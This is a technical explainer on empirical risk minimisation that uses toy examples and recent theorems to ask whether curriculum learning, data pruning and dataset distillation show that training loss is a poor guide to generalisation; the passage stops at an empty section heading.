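# Curriculum learning, data selection and dataset distillation as evidence about training loss and generalisation

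## Empirical risk minimisation and what it does and does not promise

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples so that it can label new inputs. An example might be a photograph labelled "cat", or a stretch of text labelled with the next word. A loss function measures how far each prediction is from the given label, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Training usually uses every available example, weights them equally and shuffles them. The parameters are most often adjusted by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch, computes which change in the parameters would lower the loss on that batch, and moves them a little in that direction.

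Curriculum learning changes the order of the training examples, data selection discards some of them, and dataset distillation replaces them with a few synthetic ones. Each has sometimes matched or beaten standard training on new data, and people cite these results as evidence that a low training loss is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise. Whether the results support that claim depends on what a low training loss should lead us to expect.

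### Training loss and population risk

The quantity that matters in the end is the population risk, the average loss on new examples from the distribution of interest:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ an input, $y$ its label and $\ell$ the loss. Nobody can compute $R$, because nobody knows the distribution. The training loss, or empirical risk, is the same average over the $n$ examples in hand:

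$$\hat R_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from some family of models, the one with the lowest training loss $\hat R_n$. Least squares and maximum likelihood are both examples of ERM. Vapnik's classic statement of ERM, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, presents it as an assumption that the model with the lowest training loss will have a population risk close to the minimum.

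A toy case shows how the assumption can fail. Let the input $x$ be a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label is 1 above 0.5 and 0 below, but one label in ten is wrong at random. Each model predicts 1 when $x$ is greater than a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. Each wrong prediction has a loss of 1. The population risk is then $0.1 + 0.8\,|t - 0.5|$. The best threshold is $t = 0.5$, with a risk of 0.10, which no predictor can beat.

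Suppose a sample contains five examples. Those at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 have label 0, and those at 0.7 and 0.9 have label 1. The label at 0.6 is wrong. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 fits all five, and a learner that takes the midpoint, 0.65, has zero training loss and a population risk of 0.22. The ideal threshold misclassifies one of the five examples, for a training loss of 0.20, so ERM does not select it.

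### Why minimising training loss is reasonable anyway

If a rule is chosen before looking at any data, its training loss is an average over independent draws, so by the law of large numbers it converges to the population risk as the number of draws grows. For the threshold at 0.5, the training loss typically differs from the population risk of 0.10 by about 0.13 with five examples and by about 0.003 with ten thousand.

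But ERM chooses its rule after seeing the data, by searching the whole family for the lowest training loss, and that search favours rules whose training loss is low by luck. The larger the family, the further the luckiest rule's training loss can fall below its population risk. Applying the law of large numbers to each rule separately is therefore not enough. The theory needs uniform convergence, which means that the largest gap between training loss and population risk across the family shrinks to zero as data accumulate. If no gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, the risk of the ERM choice is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best rule's risk, because it is at most $\varepsilon$ above the ERM choice's training loss, which is no higher than the best rule's training loss, which is at most $\varepsilon$ above the best rule's risk. Vapnik stresses that uniform convergence is necessary as well as sufficient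 for ERM to approach the lowest risk in the family as data accumulate.

How fast the gap shrinks depends on the family's capacity. Vapnik measures capacity by the VC dimension $h$, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For thresholds, $h = 1$. For linear rules on inputs with $d$ coordinates, it is $d + 1$. His bound for two-class problems holds for all rules simultaneously, with probability at least $1 - \eta$:

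$$R(f) < \hat R_n(f) + \sqrt{\frac{h\,(\ln(2n/h) + 1) - \ln \eta}{n}}$$

For thresholds at 95% confidence, the square root is 1.12 when $n = 5$, which makes the bound useless because no error rate is above 1. At $n = 10{,}000$ it is 0.04. A low training loss therefore certifies a low risk when there is plenty of data relative to capacity. When there is little data, Vapnik writes that even zero training error "does not guarantee a small probability of error".

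His remedy was to minimise the training loss plus a term that grows with capacity, such as weight decay, which penalises large parameters. On a set of postal digits with 9,709 training examples, a five-layer network had a test error of 5.1% after plain minimisation of the training loss. The same architecture had an error of 4.1% with a form of weight decay and 3.95% with smoothed inputs. So the theorists of ERM already knew in 1991 that plain minimisation of the training loss does not always give the lowest error on new data, and a curriculum or a pruned dataset that beats it is not, by itself, a new kind of result.

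The classical bound works less well for modern networks, because they often have far more parameters than training examples. As *A Comprehensive Survey of Dataset Distillation* (2023) points out, the training loss of such a network readily reaches zero, and the gap between population risk and training loss then equals the population risk. Training loss therefore can't rank candidate networks that all reach zero. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, review newer bounds that limit the size of the weights instead of counting them, and these can stay meaningful when parameters outnumber examples. Under these bounds, a low training loss is still informative, but only when combined with information about the network's weights.

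### Three sources of excess risk

The theory so far assumes that training finds the minimiser. Real training runs out of time. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, therefore split the excess risk of a trained model into three parts. Write $f^*$ for the best possible predictor, $f_F$ for the best one in the family, $f_n$ for the minimiser of the training loss and $\tilde f_n$ for whatever training actually returned. Averaging over random training sets,

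$$\mathbb{E}[R(\tilde f_n) - R(f^*)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(f_F) - R(f^*)]}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(f_n) - R(f_F)]}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(\tilde f_n) - R(f_n)]}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

For the single training set in the toy case, rather than the average over training sets, the approximation error is zero because the family contains the ideal threshold. The estimation error is 0.12, caused by one wrong label. Suppose training starts at $t = 0$, increases $t$ slowly and has reached only $t = 0.15$ when its steps run out. The population risk there is 0.38, so the optimisation error is 0.16.

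Jiao and colleagues still use this split, but they measure optimisation error as a gap in *training loss*, whereas Bottou and Bousquet measure it as a gap in population risk. Only the population-risk gap can be negative. If the creeping threshold had run out of steps at exactly 0.5, its training loss would have been 0.20, well above the minimum, but its population risk would have been 0.12 lower than the minimiser's.

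Under a time limit, the number of examples becomes a choice too. More data lowers the estimation error, but, as *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) notes, it probably also increases the computation needed to reach the same optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet observe that practitioners often train on a subset to finish in time. They also show, for convex problems with linearly parametrised models, that the number of SGD steps needed for a given accuracy does not depend, to leading order, on the size of the training set, so SGD could reach that accuracy before it has used every example. They conclude that for large problems stochastic methods generalise best "despite being the worst optimization algorithms". SGD is slow to minimise the training loss to high precision, but that precision matters little because the training loss is itself only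 an estimate of the risk.

### What a change of data or order can affect

None of the three techniques touches the approximation error, which belongs to the model family. They differ in how they act on the rest.

Curriculum learning presents examples from easy to hard. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) defines a curriculum as a series of reweighted training distributions that starts with easy examples, grows steadily more diverse and ends with equal weight on every example. In *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2019), a scoring function sorts the examples by difficulty and a pacing function sets how much of the sorted list is available at each step. Because the schedule ends on the full dataset, the training loss and its minimum are unchanged, so a curriculum would most obviously affect the optimisation error.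 It could change how far training gets in the allotted steps or, since gradient descent on a neural network depends on its path, where training gets stuck. Bottou and Bousquet assume for simplicity that the minimiser is unique, but a large network can have many, and an ordering might steer training towards one that has the same training loss but generalises better.

Data selection, or pruning, trains a model on a chosen subset of the real examples. A subset chosen to stand in for the whole is called a coreset. *When Less is More* (2023), for example, ranked the texts in a collection by perplexity (how poorly a reference model predicts each text) and trained a language model on only the middle half. That model's own perplexity was 0.97% better than that of a model trained on the whole collection. Selection changes the function that training minimises, so it can change the estimation error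 as well as the optimisation error, and a good subset can beat ERM on the full data even when training minimises both objectives exactly.

Dataset distillation optimises a small set of synthetic examples so that a model trained on them does well on real data. In *Dataset Distillation* (2018), Wang, Torralba and colleagues compressed the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into ten synthetic images. A small network with fixed starting weights reached 94% test accuracy when trained on those ten images, compared with 99% when trained on the originals.

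Wang and colleagues adjusted the pixels of their distilled images until a network trained on those images had a low loss *on the full real training set*. *A Survey on Dataset Distillation* (2023) likewise defines the goal as training a model on the distilled data whose loss on the original dataset matches that of a model trained on all of it, though *Diffusion Models as Dataset Distillation Priors* (2025) defines the goal by the loss on fresh draws from the data distribution. Under the older definition, a successful distillation has lowered the ordinary training loss in an unusual way, so it is odd to cite it as evidence against minimising training loss.

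### Three claims in one slogan

"Training loss is what matters" can mean at least three things:

- Lower training loss means better generalisation.
- Shuffled training on all the data is the best route to a low training loss.
- Models with equal training loss generalise equally well.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. Suppose a curriculum brings a network to a lower loss on the full training set than shuffling does in the same number of steps, and the network also does better on new data. This result would refute the claim about shuffling but support the claim that lower training loss means better generalisation. The toy thresholds at 0.61 and 0.69 both have zero training loss, but their population risks are 0.19 and 0.25, so equal training loss does not guarantee equal generalisation. This difference does not depend on the order of the examples.

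On another view, optimisation matters a great deal, but the final training loss is the wrong thing to watch. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) reports, from experiments on image classifiers, that how well a model generalises from a fixed dataset depends largely on how fast the same model learns from an endless stream of fresh examples. If that is right, a technique could improve generalisation by speeding up learning, and two models that both reach zero training loss could still generalise differently.

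### Checking the winner's loss on the full training set

When one subset or ordering of the data produces a model that performs better on new data than another, most of these cases can be distinguished by comparing the two models' losses on the *full* training set. If the better model also has the lower loss, the improvement comes from better optimisation, and training loss was a correct guide to generalisation. If it has the higher loss, the result is evidence against training loss as a guide. If the losses are equal, the result contradicts the claim that equal training loss means equal generalisation.

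Here are four imaginary runs on the five toy examples:

| Run | Final threshold | Loss on all five examples | Population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, out of steps | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Curriculum, same number of steps | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Shuffled, run to the minimum | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Example at 0.6 discarded, run to the minimum | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The curriculum run outperforms the shuffled run that ran out of steps, and its training loss is also lower, so its advantage comes from better optimisation. The pruned run outperforms the full minimiser despite having a higher loss on the full set, so better optimisation cannot explain its advantage. The pruned run's loss on its own four examples is zero, and quoting only that figure would wrongly suggest that it did better because its training loss was lower.

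Bengio and colleagues tested something close to the pruned case. They drew 50 training points from two overlapping clusters and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can, either on all the points or only on the "easy" ones, those on the correct side of the ideal boundary. Over 50 repetitions, training on the easy points alone gave 16.3% error on new data, against 17.1% for the full set. The training objective (loss plus a penalty on the weights) is convex, so a solver can find its minimum, and the machine trained on the easy points cannot have scored lower on the full-set objective than the one that minimised it. It therefore generalised slightly better without doing better on that objective. However, selecting the easy points required knowing the ideal boundary, which is what a learner is trying to find.

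The comparison needs more care for deep networks, as an earlier dispute over unsupervised pre-training shows. This technique sets a network's starting weights by training on the inputs without their labels. It improved test error, and there were two main explanations. Either it helped optimisation, in which case training error should fall, or it acted as a regulariser, a restraint on the model like weight decay, in which case training error should rise. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) trained networks on MNIST from 400 random and 400 pre-trained starting points and plotted test loss against training loss during training. With one hidden layer, the pre-trained networks reached a lower training loss. With two or three, they did not necessarily do so, but they consistently had lower test loss at the same training loss.

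An earlier experiment had instead found that pre-trained networks had lower training error as well as lower test error. Erhan and colleagues noticed that it had used early stopping, which halts a run when error on held-out data stops improving. When they removed early stopping, the pre-trained networks had higher training error but still had lower test error. Because the stopping rule can change which networks have lower training error, comparing losses only at the end of training gives weak evidence. The whole curve of test loss against training loss gives much better evidence.

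Few papers on data order show that curve. Bengio and colleagues wrote that their curricula gave "lower generalization error for the same training error", and they compared the effect to unsupervised pre-training. But their figures plot only error on unseen data, so readers cannot check whether the curricula improved optimisation or acted as regularisers.

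## Theorems on choosing a subset when the loss is minimised exactly

Suppose an engineer measures one quantity 100 times: 50 times with a good instrument, whose errors have variance 1, and 50 times with a bad one, whose errors have variance 100. The value that minimises the average squared error over all the readings is their plain average. Finding it takes one sum and one division, so there is no optimisation error. Its variance is

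$$\frac{50\times 1+50\times 100}{100^2}=0.505$$

The engineer could instead discard the bad instrument's readings. The average of the other 50 has variance $1/50 = 0.02$, about 25 times lower than that of the plain average. Under squared loss this variance is the expected excess risk, so the clean average generalises better. Its loss on the full set is higher, because the plain average minimises that loss. Over all 100 readings, the expected average squared error is 50.5 for the clean average and 49.995 for the plain average. By the comparison at the end of the previous section, this is evidence against training loss as a guide to generalisation.

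The extra readings do harm only because plain ERM gives them the same weight as the good ones. If the engineer keeps all 100 readings and weights each in inverse proportion to its variance, the variance of the estimate falls to $1/(50+0.5)=0.0198$, slightly better than with the clean readings alone. A bad reading should get a hundredth of the weight of a good one, so discarding it, which gives it zero weight, is much closer to optimal than weighting it equally. But discarding the bad readings would be worse than plain ERM if the bad instrument's variance were below 3, and discarding 50 readings at random would double the variance of the plain ERM estimate to about 1.01.

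### Noise and curvature

In *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) work out when the same thing happens in regression and classification. They start with a pool of unlabelled inputs and a surrogate model, which is any model that predicts the labels better than chance. A selection rule uses each input and the surrogate's prediction for it to set the probability of keeping that example. Someone then labels the kept examples, and training minimises the loss on them exactly. Since the rule cannot use the labels, it cannot drop the examples whose labels look wrong. In the simplest version the surrogate is ideal, so it gives the true probability of every label for every input.

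Many selection methods weight each kept example by the inverse of its probability of being kept, so that the weighted loss on the subset is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the full set. Kolossov and colleagues compare this with giving every kept example a weight of one, a deliberate change to the function being minimised.

Their error formula is short when the model has one parameter and the number of examples $n$ is large. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability of keeping an example with input $x$. At the best parameter value, let $g(x)$ be the average squared gradient of the loss for such examples, and $h(x)$ the average second derivative. Then

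$$\text{variance of the estimate}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi(x)\,g(x)]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[\pi(x)\,h(x)]\big)^2}$$

The numerator measures noise and the denominator measures curvature. The same noise moves the minimum further when the loss is flatter. Selection therefore helps when it removes a lot of noise and little curvature. For the two instruments, taking half the squared error as the loss, every reading has $h=1$, and $g$ is 1 for clean readings and 100 for noisy ones. Keeping all the readings gives $50.5/100=0.505$, and keeping only the clean half gives $(0.5/0.25)/100=0.02$.

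Curvature also explains why the unbiased schemes do badly. When a line through the origin is fitted to inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, with constant noise, an example's curvature is $x^2$, so the examples far from zero do most to determine the slope. If the full sample's error is 1, a random half of the examples has an error of 2. The best reweighted half has an error of 1.5, because reweighting restores the original curvature, and the half with the largest $|x|$, left unweighted, has an error of 1.14. Kolossov and colleagues prove that the advantage of unweighted selection over the best unbiased scheme can be arbitrarily large for other distributions of the inputs. In this example, though, the unweighted half can substitute for the full sample but doesn't improve on it, since its error is still above 1.

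### When the subset beats the full sample

Their Theorem 2 gives a condition for an actual improvement. With one parameter, dropping a small fraction of the data lowers the error if some inputs, with positive probability, satisfy

$$\frac{g(x)}{h(x)}\;>\;2\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{\mathbb{E}[h]}$$

An example must therefore be more than twice as noisy, per unit of curvature, as the sample overall. The factor of two comes from the square in the denominator of the error formula. With many parameters, $g$ and $h$ become matrices $G(x)$ and $H(x)$, with averages $G$ and $H$, and a matrix $Q$ translates parameter errors into test error. The condition is then that the score

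$$Z(x)=-\mathrm{Tr}\{G(x)H^{-1}QH^{-1}\}+2\,\mathrm{Tr}\{H(x)H^{-1}QH^{-1}GH^{-1}\}$$

is negative with positive probability.

The two-instrument example narrowly fails this condition, since 100 is less than twice 50.5. Deleting one bad reading raises the variance from 0.50500 to 0.50505, though deleting all 50 lowers it to 0.02. The condition describes only the first few deletions, so deleting more readings can still reduce the variance when the condition fails. With 60 good readings and 40 bad ones, the condition holds, and deleting a single bad reading lowers the variance.

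Removing training examples never reduces the error of a generalised linear model that is well specified (the model family includes the true relation) and trained by maximum likelihood. Generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, make the distribution of the label depend on a weighted sum of the inputs. Under these conditions, $g(x)=h(x)$ at every input, so the error formula reduces to $1/(n\,\mathbb{E}[\pi h])$, which can only increase as examples are removed.

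So the gain has to come from misspecification. According to Theorem 3, training on a selected subset beats training on everything in some misspecified problems, for both least squares and logistic regression. A simple least-squares example is $y=x+\text{noise}$, where $x$ is a standard normal variable and the noise has standard deviation $|x|$. The model is misspecified because least squares assumes the noise has constant variance. The condition holds for $|x|>2.45$, or about 1.4% of the examples. Dropping the examples with $|x|>1.7$, about 9% of the total, lowers the error by 19%, while optimal weighting would lower it by two thirds.

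The proof in the paper uses a different case, in which the true relation is a cubic curve without noise and the model is a straight line. This case needs more careful treatment, because it breaks Theorem 2's assumption that the gradient at the best parameters averages to zero at every input. Under that assumption, selecting by input cannot change the best parameters. With the cubic, cutting off the extreme inputs would tilt the best-fitting line by an amount that no quantity of data removes. The same difficulty affects logistic regression, where a yes-or-no label has no separate noise level to vary. The selection would then have to be balanced to keep the best parameters unchanged, a constraint that Kolossov and colleagues mention but do not pursue. Their other results still make the conclusion credible. A separate formula, for inputs with many dimensions, includes the shift in the best parameters,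 and it matches their simulations of misspecified logistic regression, where selected data often did better than the full sample.

Whether or not the model is well specified, keeping more examples never hurts if the selector chooses both the examples and their weights optimally. A selector allowed to keep 80 examples can match the best scheme for 60 by giving the other 20 zero weight. This argument does not cover plain ERM on the full set, which fixes every weight at one, and that is why a subset can beat it.

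### An experiment with 34,345 images

Kolossov and colleagues tested data selection on the task of detecting whether photographs from a driving dataset contained a car. They used a pretrained network to turn each of the 34,345 images in the training pool into 2,048 numbers, then fitted a logistic regression with a weight penalty to those numbers. The objective is convex, as with the support vector machine in the previous section, so better optimisation cannot explain a better result from fewer images.

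The probability of keeping an image was proportional to $[p(1-p)]^\alpha$, where $p$ is the surrogate's probability that the image contains a car. A positive $\alpha$ favours hard images, those on which the surrogate is unsure. Subsets selected with positive $\alpha$ gave a lower test error than the full pool until the kept fraction fell to about 40%. Below 30%, a mild preference for hard images ($\alpha=0.5$) did much better than keeping only the hardest. Favouring easy images was always worse than choosing at random.

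The surrogate's training on other labelled images could have added information, but the weak surrogate had seen only 1,472 of them. Together with 40% of the pool, that comes to about 15,200 labelled images, fewer than half of what the full-data model used. Stronger surrogates made no visible difference at this pool size. With a pool a tenth as large, the weak surrogate gave better subsets than the strong ones, which fits a theoretical result in the same paper that treating a surrogate's probabilities as accurate can be suboptimal.

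### Hard examples, easy examples and the quality of the labels

Keeping hard examples worked better on the images, but in the same paper's simulations, keeping easy ones worked better when there were few examples per input dimension. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) derives exact error curves for a model in which either choice can be better. Inputs are Gaussian with $d$ dimensions, and a correct linear rule gives each a true label of +1 or −1. The training labels come from another linear rule, the generator, whose direction may differ from that of the correct rule. An example is harder the closer it is to the boundary of a third rule, the pruning oracle.

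The quality of the generator or the oracle is the cosine $\rho$ of the angle between its direction and the correct one. A rule with cosine $\rho$ has an error rate of $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, so a generator tilted by 18 degrees mislabels 10% of the examples. The learner fits a linear function to the ±1 labels by least squares with a small penalty on the weights, and predicts the sign of the result.

Their main theorem on pruning fixes the fraction of examples to keep and assumes abundant data, a vanishing penalty and a nearly perfect oracle. Under these conditions, keeping the hardest examples is optimal if the generator is also nearly perfect, and keeping the easiest is optimal if the generator is poor. Wrong labels occur between the generator's boundary and the correct one, and the easiest examples seldom fall there because they are far from the correct boundary.

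Discarding correctly labelled examples can help because of the squared-error loss. When the label is 1, outputs of 3 and −1 have the same loss, although only 3 has the correct sign. Easy examples produce many such large, correct outputs, and their loss shifts the fitted direction even though they are already classified correctly. A linear model is misspecified for a label that jumps from −1 to +1, so the gain from pruning does not contradict the result of Kolossov and colleagues for well-specified models.

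Dohmatob and colleagues then varied the fraction of examples kept. They compared keeping the hardest examples with keeping a random subset of the same size, for each combination of small or large dataset and good or poor generator. Using all the data gave the lowest error in three of the four combinations. The exception was abundant data with correct labels, where heavy pruning gave the lowest error. They did not test keeping the easiest examples, so the comparison does not show whether that could beat using the full set when labels are poor.

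Results on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, followed the predicted pattern. One pretrained classifier supplied both the labels and the difficulty scores. Keeping easy examples worked better when that classifier had been trained on 160,000 images, while keeping hard ones worked better when it had been trained on all 1.2 million. Dohmatob and colleagues offer the same explanation for reports that about 1,000 chosen problems can be enough to teach a language model mathematical reasoning.

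### The most extreme pruning result

The strongest theorem of this kind is in a later paper by the first of these authors. Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, keeps the squared loss and assumes that both the labels and the pruning direction are perfect. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and $n$ much larger than $d$, training on everything gives an error rate of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The best possible pruning brings it down to

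$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{6\pi}}\cdot\frac{d}{n}\approx 0.230\,\frac{d}{n}$$

and does so by keeping only about $2d$ examples. With 100 dimensions and 100,000 examples, the formulas give an error rate of about 0.76% for the full set and 0.023% for the best 200 examples.

Those 200 examples lie in two thin bands, one on each side of the boundary and a small distance $t$ from it, so they are not quite the hardest. Within the bands, the distance from the boundary is nearly constant, so the label is almost exactly the signed distance divided by $t$, which is a linear function of the input. The linear model is therefore well specified on the selected examples. Keeping the hardest examples instead would include those right next to the boundary, where this approximation fails, and gives a slightly worse constant, 0.266 instead of 0.230.

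The number $2d$ comes from a trade-off. A thinner band makes the labels closer to linear, but it contains fewer examples. Least squares becomes unstable as the number of examples $m$ falls towards the number of weights $d$. The squared error is proportional to $m^2/(m-d)$, which is smallest at $m=2d$.

The 33-fold improvement is weaker evidence about training loss than its size suggests. The pruner has to know the correct boundary exactly, which is what training is meant to find. The slow rate also comes from using the squared loss. Since the labels are perfect, some linear rule classifies all 100,000 examples correctly, and standard bounds for the noise-free case give any such rule an error of order $d/n$, up to a logarithm, without discarding any data. The least-squares fit to the full set minimises the squared training loss but misclassifies roughly 760 of the training examples, so it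 is far from minimising the classification error on them. A poor choice of loss explains the result at least as well as a surplus of data does.

When examples are scarce ($n$ much smaller than $d$), Dohmatob finds that keeping the easiest examples is optimal. With perfect labels and a perfect pruner, the best share to keep is about 54%. The gain is small. With 100 dimensions per example, the formulas give an error rate of 47.1% instead of 47.5%. In regression, where the label is a number and the linear model is correct, using every example is optimal, which again agrees with the limit for well-specified models.

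Dohmatob derives the general formulas with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. For squared loss with simple keep-or-drop rules, these formulas match those Dohmatob and colleagues had obtained from random matrix theory.

### How few examples can replace the full set

Very small subsets, such as $2d$ examples out of 100,000, can often reproduce the result of full training. In *Data Selection for ERMs*, Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2025) ask how close a learner can get to the lowest loss on a whole dataset when it trains on only the best $m$ examples.

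When estimating a mean under squared loss, averaging the best $m$ readings, with repeats allowed, always gives a loss on the full dataset within a factor of $2m/(2m-1)$ of the minimum. With one reading the loss can be twice the minimum, and with ten it is at most 5.3% above the minimum. This factor cannot be improved, because a dataset of $2m-1$ zeros and a single 1 attains it. No average of $m$ readings from that dataset is closer than $1/(2m)$ to the true mean.

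If a hyperplane in $d$ dimensions separates two classes perfectly, and a linear learner picks the separating hyperplane with the widest margin, then $d+1$ well-chosen examples are enough to classify the whole dataset correctly. With $d$ examples or fewer, the error is as high as one half on some datasets.

For two-class problems in general, Hanneke and colleagues allow any dataset and any learner that minimises the training error over its family of classifiers. They show that the worst-case excess error behaves in one of three ways as $m$ grows:

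- It stays at 1 for every $m$ if the VC dimension of the family is infinite.
- It shrinks roughly as $1/m$ if the VC dimension is finite but the star number is infinite. The star number is the largest number of points at which the family can change a classifier's label one point at a time, leaving the others alone.
- It reaches exactly zero at some finite $m$ if the star number is finite.

Random examples, by comparison, give an excess error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

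Thresholds on a line have a finite star number. In the five-example toy case from the previous section, the examples at 0.6 and 0.7 form a perfect subset. Training on those two gives a threshold of 0.65, the same as training on all five, so it reproduces the damage from the wrong label at 0.6. Hanneke and colleagues measure success by the loss on the full dataset, so their theorems show how little data can be enough to reach a low training loss, without providing a reason to pursue a different goal.

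### Finding the better subset

Other pairs from the toy dataset do better. Training on the examples at 0.3 and 0.7 puts the threshold at 0.5, the ideal value, with a risk of 0.10. But training on the pair at 0.6 and 0.9 gives a threshold of 0.75 and a risk of 0.30. Each threshold fits its own two training examples perfectly, so choosing between the pairs requires already knowing that the ideal threshold is 0.5.

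*Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018) studies a teacher who knows the correct parameter but can communicate it only by giving the learner a subset of a random sample. For noise-free thresholds, the full sample gives an error of order $1/n$, while the pair of points most symmetric around the true threshold gives an error of order $1/n^2$. For the mean of a normal distribution, the full sample gives an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, while the best subset of size $k$ gives an error of about $n^{-k}$. For example, the average of 100 readings with variance 1 is typically off by about 0.08, while the single reading closest to the true mean is typically off by about 0.013.

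All 100 readings are equally reliable here, and their plain average is the best unbiased estimate. But 100 readings have about $10^{29}$ subsets of size 50, and some of those will, by luck, have an average almost exactly equal to the truth. Ma and colleagues call the task a coding problem, in which the teacher encodes the answer in the choice of examples. The fact that a better subset exists is therefore not evidence that the other examples were harmful or that minimising the full training loss was a mistake.

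Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards Faithful Data Selection* that a selector without the answer sometimes cannot find a good subset, however hard it studies the data. They split the excess risk after selection into two parts. The compression error is the excess risk of the best subset of the permitted size, and the selection error is the additional excess risk from choosing a different one. Their theorem concerns whether anyone can identify a good subset, whereas the results of Hanneke and colleagues concern whether one exists.

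The selector sees $n$ training examples and a separate validation set of $v$ examples, and must keep a fraction $q$ of the training set. For any $q$ below one third and large enough $n$, Inane and colleagues construct a family of classification problems in which perfect prediction is possible. One particular learner achieves vanishing error on all of them, both when it trains on the full set and when it trains on its best subset. Yet for every learner and every selection method, some problem in the family makes the expected excess risk at least

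$$\frac{q\,(1/3-q)^2}{264}\cdot\frac{n}{n+v}$$

This holds however much computation the selector uses. If the compression error vanishes, the selection error must account for the whole bound, and the bound goes to zero only if the validation set grows much faster than the training set. (The paper's introduction announces the result for every kept fraction, but the theorem covers only those below one third.)

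The construction uses about as many rare subgroups as there are training examples. Each subgroup corresponds to a link in a network where three links meet at every junction, and the labels of those three links must sum to zero. A learner can therefore usually work out a label missing from the sample from the labels of neighbouring links. The difficult test questions concern only certain links, and almost nothing in the data indicates which. A selector who knows which links matter can keep just the examples that determine their labels, but one who does not must preserve the information about all the labels. The junction rules make about two thirds of that information redundant, and the remaining third does not fit into a subset smaller than a third of the data. Training on the full dataset avoids this problem because it keeps all the information.

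The bound is more informative about the rate than about the size of the error. For $q=0.1$ and no validation data, it guarantees an excess risk of at least only 0.00002, or two extra mistakes in 100,000. It also concerns the worst problem in a family built to be difficult, and ordinary datasets may be much easier.

The corresponding positive result is not much more encouraging. With unlimited computation, a selector could train on every possible subset and use a validation set to pick the best one. Inane and colleagues note that a validation set of order $qn/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for a selection error of $\varepsilon$. For choosing 1,000 examples out of 10,000 with a selection error of 0.01, this gives about ten million validation examples, which would be more useful as training data. Inane and colleagues instead look for subsets that produce nearly the same model as training on the full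 data.

The engineer can still spot the bad instrument. The spread of each instrument's readings shows which is worse, without any knowledge of the true value, and the choice is between a handful of options instead of $10^{29}$. Similarly, the selection rule in the image experiment had one adjustable exponent. Kolossov and colleagues tried seven values and the two extremes, and used 3,665 validation images to choose among them. Comparing a few selection rules carries little risk of picking one that did well only by chance, for the same reason that ERM is safer over a small family of models than over a large one.

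An argument based on a better subset therefore needs to give a rule for finding that subset and state what information the rule uses. The full-data run should then use the same information. For example, an engineer who knows the two variances can reweight the readings instead of discarding half of them, which lowers the variance of the estimate from 0.02 to 0.0198.

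## Theorems on data order when training stops early or gets stuck

The theorems on subsets assume that training reaches the minimiser of its loss. If that minimiser is unique, the order of the examples does not affect the final model. The theoretical case for curricula applies when training does not reach the minimiser. Gradient descent with a limited budget stops at a point that depends on the examples used along the way and their order. The sequence of examples is therefore a choice, like the model family or the loss, and some sequences lead to a lower population risk than others.

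A model with one parameter $\theta$ and two training examples shows that data order can change the training loss when training stops early. The losses on the examples are $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $2\theta^2$. Training starts at $\theta=0$ with a step size of 0.2 and uses each example once. If the first example comes first, its gradient of −1 moves $\theta$ to 0.2, and the second example's gradient of 0.8 moves it back to 0.04. In the reverse order, the second example has zero gradient and leaves $\theta$ at 0, and the first example moves it to 0.2, which minimises the sum of the two losses. The average training loss is 0.232 after the first order and 0.200 after the second.

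The second order gives a lower training loss here, but it gives a lower population risk only if the best $\theta$ for new data is also near 0.2. If the best value were 0, the first order would generalise better despite its higher training loss.

More passes do not remove the difference by themselves. At a step size of 0.2, a second pass in the better order overshoots to 0.232, and further passes settle at 0.238. The other order settles at 0.048. Each pass ends with a full step towards whichever example came last, so the last example keeps an advantage. For a general step size $\eta$, the two resting points are

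$$\frac{1-4\eta}{5-4\eta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{5-4\eta}$$

and both approach 0.2 as $\eta$ shrinks. At $\eta=0.01$ they are 0.194 and 0.202. Small steps need many passes to get anywhere near these points, so the order effect disappears only when training combines enough passes with shrinking steps. A non-convex loss is different, because an early example can send training into one valley rather than another, and later passes may never get it out.

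### Curricula as continuation methods

Bengio and colleagues hypothesised that a curriculum speeds up convergence and, when the loss is non-convex, also leads to better local minima. They compared curricula to continuation methods, which minimise a function with many local minima by first minimising a heavily smoothed version of it, then gradually removing the smoothing while tracking the minimum. In a curriculum, the loss on the easy examples corresponds to the smoothed function, and the loss on the full training set corresponds to the original function.

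This is a heuristic, not a theorem, because leaving out hard examples is not the same as smoothing the loss. Nothing guarantees that the loss on the easy examples has fewer local minima, or that its minimum lies near a good minimum of the full loss. Hacohen and Weinshall later gave an analysis in which a curriculum makes the loss landscape steeper without moving the global minimum. A steeper landscape could explain faster training, but an unchanged global minimum does not determine which local minimum a particular run will find.

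### Faster steps on convex problems

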